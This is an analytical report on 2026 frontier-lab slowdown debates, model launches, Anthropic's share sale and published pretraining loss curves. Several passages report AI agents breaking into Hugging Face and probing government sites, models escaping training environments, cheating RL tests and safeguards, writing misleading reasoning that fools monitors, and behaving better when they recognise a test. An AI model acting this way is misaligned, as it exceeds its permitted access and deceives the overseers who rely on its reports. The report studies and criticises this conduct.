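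The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that the danger had become so great that a lab should stop even if no other lab did. He didn't see this as a prisoner's dilemma, because one lab stopping makes it easier for others to follow. Mowshowitz didn't think the danger had reached that point, though he had become less sure over the previous two weeks. The pauses can't settle the disagreement, because no lab stopped all its frontier work and none stopped long enough to find out whether others would follow.

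OpenAI said it was raising its standards as models became more capable, not simply reacting to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that in September the company promised to resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described moving training into offline environments and having the company's strongest models attack them. Those attacks found further ways out.

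Anthropic responded partly by bringing in the evaluator METR. According to Anthropic's own assessment of the incidents, it gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR was to investigate what had happened, but the agreement didn't give it authority to decide when training could resume. Anthropic said it had put safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, but wrote that slowing down the whole field would require coordination with government and checks that outsiders could verify. Over 1,100 employees of leading labs had asked for a mechanism of this kind that summer.

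By the end of November, OpenAI was making much the same argument. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company's position was that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, so all labs should have to meet the same conditions before going further. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that OpenAI published its proposal within hours of Anthropic's announcement that it would delay its next pretraining run, and that Anthropic said no particular incident had forced the delay.

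## Calls for a slowdown and new launches, July to November 2026

Two companies paused parts of their training for a few weeks that summer. Over the same months, many people inside the labs asked for a way to slow down the whole field, yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google launched nine major models between September 1 and November 18. Critics concluded that the warnings were marketing. Others saw a collective-action problem, in which each lab would slow down if the rest did but would lose too much by doing so alone. Labs would issue warnings and launch models at the same time under either explanation, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

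| 2026 | Calls to slow down | Launches |
|---|---|---|
| July 28 | "Pacing the Frontier" letter | |
| September 1 | | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| September 3 | | GPT-6 Astra |
| September 8 | An Anthropic researcher resigns in protest | |
| September 12 | Amodei's essay | |
| Between September 3 and November 9 | | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| From about October 1 | | Gemini 4 series, four models in seven weeks |
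| November 9 | | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| By November 17 | | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| November 18 | Statement against Anthropic | Gemini 4 Neon, the fourth of the series |
| November 19 | Protest as Anthropic's shares start trading | |

### What the calls asked for

The July letter had 1,134 signers on its first day, all employees of companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By early August it had 1,324, according to Willison (2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

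The signers asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). A lab could therefore endorse the letter and launch a model the next day without contradicting itself.

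In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that the labs must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

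He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to show the problems that researchers needed to study. Current models do show them, and he believed that one or two extra years of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives embedded evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that outsiders can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
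2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would be legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, which requires some way to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't slow anything down. Amodei also wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training, and that progress would "still seem fast". On this definition, Anthropic could release a model soon after the essay if it had spent enough time making it safe, but the essay gives no number of weeks or rate of progress that would count as too fast. Altman and Musk supported the essay, but the evaluators were the only measure of Anthropic's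 that a rival could have copied.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement* and published it in November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it, and conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accept that rivals are in the same race, but single out Anthropic because, they say, it uses its reputation for safety to gain money and influence. The statement had passed 1,000 signatures by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety.

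### The launches

GPT-6 Astra came out nine days before Amodei's essay. At the launch OpenAI reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a model learns to solve unfamiliar environments, while Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI had changed two settings for Astra's run, which it said better matched real use, so the models may not have taken the test under equal conditions. OpenAI also published scores for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, then two days old:

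| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.1% | 67.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 65.7 |

The last row of OpenAI's own table is a combined score from an independent tester, and it shows the company's rival ahead. OpenAI still called Astra the world's most intelligent model. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

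OpenAI admitted that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests where OpenAI asked the models to evade monitoring. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying at the launch that the company would not accept a loss of monitoring "beyond a certain level" and would "withhold scaling" until it regained confidence. OpenAI launched Astra despite the loss found in its tests, and because it has not published a limit, outsiders can't tell how close Astra came to it.

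Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index on October 28, though only selected users had access. Gemini 4 Neon followed three weeks later and placed third. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models scored about 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. Anthropic charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than OpenAI's launch price for Astra.

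These scores show no slowdown in the improvement of publicly available models. Anthropic's best public model had scored 164 on Epoch AI's index in September, so the company's top score rose about ten points in ten weeks. At the usual rate of 16.6 points a year, it would have risen about three. Single scores are uncertain by several points, and a release can include work finished months earlier, so the gain doesn't establish that Anthropic's research tripled its pace.

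### A new model before the share sale

A week after Amodei's essay, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its initial public offering (IPO) to counter OpenAI's momentum. The report, which The Straits Times published as *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), relied on three unnamed sources. One said that Anthropic was evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision. Anthropic declined to comment.

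Astra's early sales had worried some potential investors. It accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by Ramp, an expense platform, against about 8% for Claude Fable. These figures cover only one model from each company, so they don't show that OpenAI was selling more to businesses overall. On OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to different models, users spent more on OpenAI than on Anthropic in one week of September, for the first time in over two and a half years. But developers there can switch models easily, so they may switch back just as quickly.

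Other investors weren't worried, because large companies take a long time to change suppliers. Anthropic's revenue was also running at over $65 billion a year by the end of July, compared with over $40 billion for OpenAI.

The sources didn't name the model. It could have been Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, and in either case Anthropic had probably done much of the training before Astra came out. The story is therefore evidence about when Anthropic would launch a model, but little evidence about whether it would have built one without the competition. It is still unusually direct evidence of motive, which launch dates alone could not establish, because people with knowledge of the discussions said the company was responding to a rival.

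### How a listing changes the timing

Anthropic's IPO, the largest ever, raised over $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. If a well-received launch had let Anthropic sell the same shares for 5% more, it would have raised another $4 billion. A launch a month after the sale could still raise the share price, but Anthropic would not receive the gain on shares it had already sold. The company therefore has a reason to release a finished model before the sale, even if customers would gladly wait.

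Anthropic's filings show that less than a third of its computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, so investors were mostly funding future models. Fortune reported from the November filing that revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and that an operating profit turned into a loss. Executives meeting investors that autumn therefore had good reason to want a leading model to show them.

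A listing can also make a company more cautious. A serious incident just before the share sale could have cost Anthropic far more than a launch would have earned, and one soon afterwards could have led to lawsuits from new shareholders. Anthropic had already postponed its IPO, and a company that can move its listing can wait for a model's safety tests to finish. Altman removed the pressure of a listing for OpenAI on September 12, the day of Amodei's essay, by confirming that it would not go public in 2026. He said that concerns about AI safety made it a bad time. OpenAI's large losses were another reason to wait, so it may have given up less than it appears.

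Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. The release came 69 days after Fable 5.1, compared with 84 days between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. At the earlier interval, Fable 5.2 would have come out on November 24, five days after trading began. This is consistent with Anthropic having hurried, but two intervals are too few to define a normal schedule, and faster research would also shorten them. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) relays that this was Anthropic's first release since METR's finding, published four days earlier, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

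### The case for hypocrisy

The charge of hypocrisy is that the companies seem to tell different audiences different things. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. The Center also points to Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause, and accuses the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills. Amodei had written in September that self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all", which would be hard to reconcile with the alleged pitch to investors.

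Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). But companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk when they sell shares, so the warning is weak evidence that the company was sincere. Anthropic told Nolan that it was still trying to create a "race to the top" on safety.

Former lab employees made similar accusations. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of research there and at OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), he said both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. On the day of the listing, he joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters who wanted a ban on self-improving AI.

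An impressive range of people signed the November statement, but that doesn't settle much. They include Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. These two would want opposite things from Anthropic, so their agreement shows that both distrust the company but doesn't support any particular slowdown. Most signers also have no inside knowledge of Anthropic, and some have worked for its rivals.

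### The case for a collective-action problem

The labs' leaders may instead mean what they say but be unable to act on it alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among AI developers that progress might soon have to slow, but that no lab could risk stopping first. A chief executive in that position would ask for rules that apply to everyone and keep launching models until those rules exist. Some of the formal race models describe the same problem.

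Amodei's plan fits this explanation because all the steps that would limit capabilities depend on other people. The July letter fits it too, since its signers came from competing companies and asked for something none of their employers could build alone. Any delay also quickly hurt labs commercially, as Astra's early sales showed.

But a lab can use this argument to excuse almost anything. It explains why Anthropic wouldn't halt for a year while OpenAI continued, but it is a less convincing reason for not holding Fable 5.2 another month. The top-ranked model on the market had been changing every few weeks, and investors told Reuters they expected this to continue.

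### Evidence that could separate them

A company's lobbying is probably the best test of whether it would slow down if its rivals did, because such a lab should welcome a law that binds them all. A lab that only wants credit for caution should praise regulation in general but resist specific bills. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI answered that it was working on safeguards that governments didn't yet require, such as a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

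Anthropic's record is also mixed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from the company that was stronger than a competing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. The draft would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. A company can honestly object to a badly written bill, so the details matter. But fear of being the only company to slow down doesn't easily explain opposition to audits that would also have applied to competitors.

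A company's sacrifices also help distinguish between the explanations, particularly if it doesn't advertise them. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for a month in April, which counts in its favor because it didn't disclose the freeze until August. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic also said in August that it had no plan to release "Model 2", an internal model apparently stronger than Mythos, though it wasn't slowing development broadly. Withholding the model meant giving up possible sales, but Anthropic could still use it for its own research.

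The most direct test would be for one lab to slow down for several months, let outsiders verify the slowdown, and see whether the others followed. No lab has tried this. Internal messages about launch dates could also help if they showed whether executives overruled safety staff who wanted more time, and whether anyone discussed the share sale.

On the existing evidence, competition explains most of the launches without assuming any dishonesty, but it explains the lobbying much less well. The companies seem willing in principle to accept limits that apply to everyone, while trying to shape those limits in their own favor, as firms in most industries do.

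### Staff who oppose releasing the strongest models

By late November, some employees thought a slowdown in public releases might come anyway. On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates about this told her that the models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests, and that recent advances had shocked researchers.

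The sources gave two main technical reasons. More capable models are better at cheating on the tests used in reinforcement learning, including by getting around safeguards. The newest models also show less of their reasoning, and some have written misleading explanations that satisfy the people or software monitoring them. If a model can fool its testers, testing it for longer may not make it much safer to release.

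Some employees thought the problems were fixable. Others wanted the companies to keep future frontier models for internal use, perhaps offering outsiders narrower products for science or business, and some wanted to stop training new models altogether. Several feared that executives would put profit first, or said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but a small share of the staff at these companies. Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist. The report therefore establishes that the internal debate was serious, but not how many employees were on each side. Unlike the July letter, it has no list of signers to count.

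OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might hold back even at a cost. The Hugging Face break-in showed that Anthropic is right about internal models, which is a strong objection to the internal-only option. A lab that stopped selling its best models would lose revenue, but it could still use them to build their successors, and rivals and governments would know less about how far ahead it was. Competition over public releases would slow, but labs could keep racing to build the strongest internal model with less outside scrutiny.

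## OpenAI and Anthropic publish their pretraining loss curves

A lab can race to build the strongest internal model without outsiders noticing, so checking whether labs have slowed down requires a measure that covers unreleased models. In late 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic published one, the pretraining loss of their models going back to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants labs to agree on levels of loss that they won't go below until monitoring improves. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks such a limit would miss much of the progress and could push labs towards riskier training.

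### OpenAI's figures and proposal

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures on November 22. They cover 13 models, all measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code. The two oldest values below are rounded and come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The others come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

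| Model | Date | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

Pachocki says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. He also thinks pretraining methods could advance in a similar burst as soon as 2027. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to those advances.

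He therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. A lab at the limit could keep applying reinforcement learning (RL) to its existing base models, but it couldn't train a better one.

Pretraining loss sums up a broad range of abilities in one number and saturates more slowly than benchmarks do. It can also warn of abilities that nobody has tested for, and a lab can measure it before RL begins. OpenAI's incidents that summer happened during testing and RL, so an earlier measure would leave time to prepare.

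Pachocki also named four difficulties, which *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Different labs' loss values are hard to compare, a given loss doesn't correspond to a particular danger, the measure leaves out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Setting a limit of 0.70 would therefore require guessing what a model at that level can do.

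### How fast OpenAI's loss is falling

Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few models, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10. METR sensibly left the unreleased model out of the calculation, since the other models have release dates and including it would make recent progress look faster.

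At the newer rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. A limit in that range would start to constrain OpenAI in early 2027. At the older rate, reaching 0.70 would take almost a year and a half.

Part of the acceleration could come from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz notes in Don't Worry About the Vase that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well overall will have an 11% higher loss per token. The nearly flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-4o could therefore hide real progress, which would make the later fall look more sudden than it was.

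The philosopher Toby Ord also suspected that the curve's shape was an artifact. One version of this criticism is that newer models train on more code, so a test made of code makes them look better than they are. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that his own results changed little whether he measured open models' perplexity on code, web pages or other text. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artifact, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small.

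gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the numbers but disputes their cause, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a base model called Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming together at once. Spud appeared around the time of METR's February breakpoint. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and then used computing power it hadn't been able to use before. gw thinks METR should have included this explanation in its report.

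The choice of starting point partly supports gw. GPT-4.5 already had a loss of 0.876 in February 2025. From there to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.115 in 21 months, or about 0.067 a year, which is three times the old rate rather than seven times. GPT-4.5 was unusually large, so starting from it probably understates the acceleration. But Altman also admitted that OpenAI had fallen behind in pretraining, so some of the steep fall must be recovery.

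The curve also fits poorly with benchmark scores. Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) sped up much less in 2026 than the improvement in loss did. In a note published on December 5, three METR researchers suggested a possible explanation, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text a model writes while it works on an answer. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that this is a hypothesis and that METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its usual reports. The hypothesis would partly explain the timing. Models learned to reason at length in 2024 and 2025, which raised their scores while OpenAI's loss stayed nearly flat. Better base models could then have kept the scores rising at a similar rate in 2026.

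### Anthropic's reply

On December 4, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's own curve. He also gave scores on the AECI, Anthropic's own capabilities index. 机器之心 reports them along with the losses, and dates Fable 5.1 to August, though Anthropic released it on September 1:

| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
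|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
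| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Comparing the two companies' numbers directly would absurdly put Claude 1, from 2023, far ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Units matter because, if a lab's tokens average four characters, a loss of 0.8 per token becomes 0.2 per character. The choice of data also matters, because some text is much easier to predict.

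Anthropic's curve bends less than OpenAI's. Its loss fell by about 0.017 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by 0.026 a year from there to Mythos Preview, and by 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. If the last period ends at the November internal model instead, the rate is about 0.041 a year, or 2.4 times the first rate. Mixing public and internal models this way overstates recent progress, yet the change is still far smaller than OpenAI's sevenfold one. The comparison is rough, but it supports gw's explanation, because a field-wide breakthrough in pretraining should have bent both curves by similar amounts.

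Computing power doesn't explain much of Anthropic's progress either. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. That figure is the threshold in some American AI laws, and Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding it in a single run. Anthropic still needs enormous amounts of computing power for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

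### How far internal models run ahead

The figures allow a better estimate of how long labs keep their strongest models internal before releasing them. Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238 in August and released Fable 5.2, with a loss of 0.237, on November 9. The lag was 10 to 14 weeks, depending on the day in August. The losses are so close that Fable 5.2 may use the same base model or a slightly improved one.

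The lag is shorter when measured by finished ability. The August model scored 175.8, and a public model, Opus 5.5, overtook it within two months, scoring 177.4 in September. Anthropic may not have finished post-training the August model when it recorded that score. The September internal model, which scored 181.8, has kept its lead longer. No public Claude had matched it when Kaplan's post appeared at least nine weeks later.

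The November internal model, which Kaplan says is the strongest one Anthropic uses internally, is 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2. Converting this into time requires a rate of progress:

| Rate | Points a year | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public models, Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 | 23 | 3.6 months |
| Recent AECI trend | 29 | 2.9 months |
| Anthropic's internal models, August to November | 42 | 2.0 months |

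In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used the middle rate to analyze METR's data on Anthropic. Two internal models in that data were only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks, ahead of public models with the same dates, so the lead isn't constant. Wissner-Gross relayed a lower estimate of 1.7 months for the current lead.

OpenAI's unreleased model has a loss 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's. At METR's newer rate, that is about 2.2 months of progress. Both labs therefore seem to be roughly two to three months ahead of the models they sell, and a rival that watched only public releases would discover cheating on a slowdown with roughly the same delay.

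### What loss leaves out

Kaplan's first objection to a limit is that loss doesn't register anything a model learns through RL. He uses OpenAI's own models as an example:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three successive Sonnet models from Anthropic had nearly identical losses of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

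Between May 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o3 and gained 22 points with almost no improvement in pretraining loss. The frontier normally gains 16.6 points a year on a similar scale from Epoch AI. A limit on loss set at GPT-4o's level would have done little or nothing to slow OpenAI during those eleven months.

That period may be a poor guide, because OpenAI was applying a new method that had plenty of easy gains left. Ivanov's open models cover a longer period, and those with equally good bases still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall. If the same held for the leading closed labs, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if a cap left labs with no other way to improve.

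There is also some evidence that RL improves a narrower range of abilities than the benchmarks suggest. In April 2026, Epoch AI found acceleration in every measure it checked except one based on WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL hasn't focused on that kind of work. If so, limiting pretraining would restrain more of a model's general ability than index scores imply.

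Kaplan has shown that a loss limit wouldn't be enough alone. Pachocki had already raised this problem and wanted limits to use other measurements as well.

### Making the loss look worse

Once a measure becomes a target, people change their behavior to suit it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Kaplan argues that loss is especially vulnerable because a lab can make it worse while giving up almost nothing.

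A lab could make its loss look worse without falsifying anything. Developers normally make smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, and a lab could change that schedule. It could add other training goals alongside predicting the next token, or switch to text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage instead of writing it in order. It could also let the format of its training data drift from that of the test. After RL, the model might be just as capable, and the lab would lose no sales because customers don't pay for low loss. To get a worse score on a broad capability index, the lab would have to sell a worse product or deliberately misreport its results, and auditors could catch misreporting more easily.

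Larsen and colleagues share this concern. Auditors could read a lab's training code and data, and train the model further to bring out abilities the lab had hidden. But it may be unclear what counts as cheating. A lab might change its tokenizer or training objective for a good scientific reason and incidentally end up with a higher loss. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice the worst cases and think the rules could improve over time.

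Both companies have committed to embedded evaluators, who could do some of this checking. Larsen and colleagues also think a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset, which would remove the differences in test text. Competition would still push labs towards ambiguous cases, where no evaluator could confidently say that a lab had broken a rule.

### Would a cap make training riskier?

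Kaplan's third objection is that a cap would change how labs train. If they couldn't build better base models, they would apply much more RL to smaller, cheaper ones. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage, where it wouldn't count toward the cap.

Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and a model trained intensively in one with flawed grading can learn to cheat for high scores. The company links some of its recent alignment incidents to such environments. Next-token prediction, by contrast, is a simple objective, and in Anthropic's experience, smarter base models generalize better from alignment training.

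As evidence, Kaplan published misalignment scores for four Claude models that went through post-training at about the same time. Lower is better:

| Model, from the smallest base to the largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The scores improve steadily, by 16% in total, but Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognizing that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. More seriously, the four models differ mainly in their base, so Kaplan's figures don't test the choice a cap would force between a strong base with moderate RL and a weaker base with a lot of RL.

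OpenAI has the opposite worry, because it found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible, and Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its reasoning when asked to. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors get better too, and he considers unrestrained RL the greater risk. His reply only partly addresses the worry, since a better monitor can judge a model's actions more accurately but still can't read reasoning that the model never wrote down.

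He would rather keep loss as an early warning and track several other things with it:

- the general capabilities of finished models
- their ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much humans remain involved

Embedded evaluators would test the strongest internal models, and labs would wait some days before using a new one for capabilities research. Lorica similarly argues that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance. This broader approach would be harder to game than a single number, but it would also give labs more to argue about when deciding whether someone has exceeded a limit.

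### Overhang, and the case for a limit anyway

Larsen and colleagues raise another problem, which they call overhang, where unused progress builds up during a limit. A cap on loss stops a lab from training a better base model, but its researchers can keep finding better ways to train one. If the cap ends, or the lab breaks it, the lab can apply all those methods at once. Someone could also steal or leak the unused methods, which would help other developers.

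OpenAI's loss has recently fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, or 0.078 every six months. If a cap held it at 0.732 for six months while researchers kept finding improvements at that pace, OpenAI's next full run could land near 0.65. That would skip the 0.68 to 0.70 range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities, leaving no intermediate model on which to test safeguards. The real jump would probably be smaller, because researchers learn from large runs and would also lack a stronger model to help them.

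Almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. A lab that moves chips from capabilities to safety research can move them back, and a lab that delays releases builds up unreleased models. A loss cap creates somewhat less overhang than a cap on all capabilities, because labs can keep using their post-training advances as they find them.

Larsen and colleagues still favor a loss limit. They think overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the later burst does more damage than the extra time was worth, and that the burst may never come if the limit lasts or labs lift it gradually. They accept that RL could continue, and think today's base models may be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI better than any human researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. But they see this as a reason to add more limits. They think an incomplete limit would do harm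 mainly if it took the place of a better one, and that it is more likely to make further rules easier to adopt.

They would prefer a rule that also restricts research into better pretraining methods. That would reduce the overhang but be much harder to enforce, because a promising idea is easier to hide than a training run on tens of thousands of chips. They also want a reasonable third party to judge whether labs comply, but Pachocki didn't name one.

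Their argument is strongest for a short limit with a specific safety goal, because a few extra months have clear value if researchers know what they need to finish. It is weaker for a cap with no agreed way to end it.

### What publishing did to the race

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but wrote that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Rivals learned that OpenAI had recovered from its trouble with pretraining and already had a better base model than Astra's. They also learned roughly where he expected the next large gains.

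Anthropic matched OpenAI's disclosure in twelve days. Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind", which is unusually clear evidence that one lab copied another's openness. Other people had also applied pressure. Cotra hoped other companies would follow OpenAI, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google by name to do the same, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had.

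According to Don't Worry About the Vase, Nathan Calvin suspected that the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment in early November included loss figures like the ones OpenAI published, though he had no inside information. If he was right, Anthropic published in December what it had considered too useful to rivals a month earlier. OpenAI's disclosure would explain the change, because it would have made Anthropic's silence look worse.

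But Anthropic copied the transparency and did not adopt the limit. A lab that publishes a curve gives up some secrecy, whereas a binding limit could delay it by months. The disclosure was also good publicity, because Anthropic had been selling shares to the public for two weeks and Kaplan's figures showed investors a model well ahead of any model on sale.

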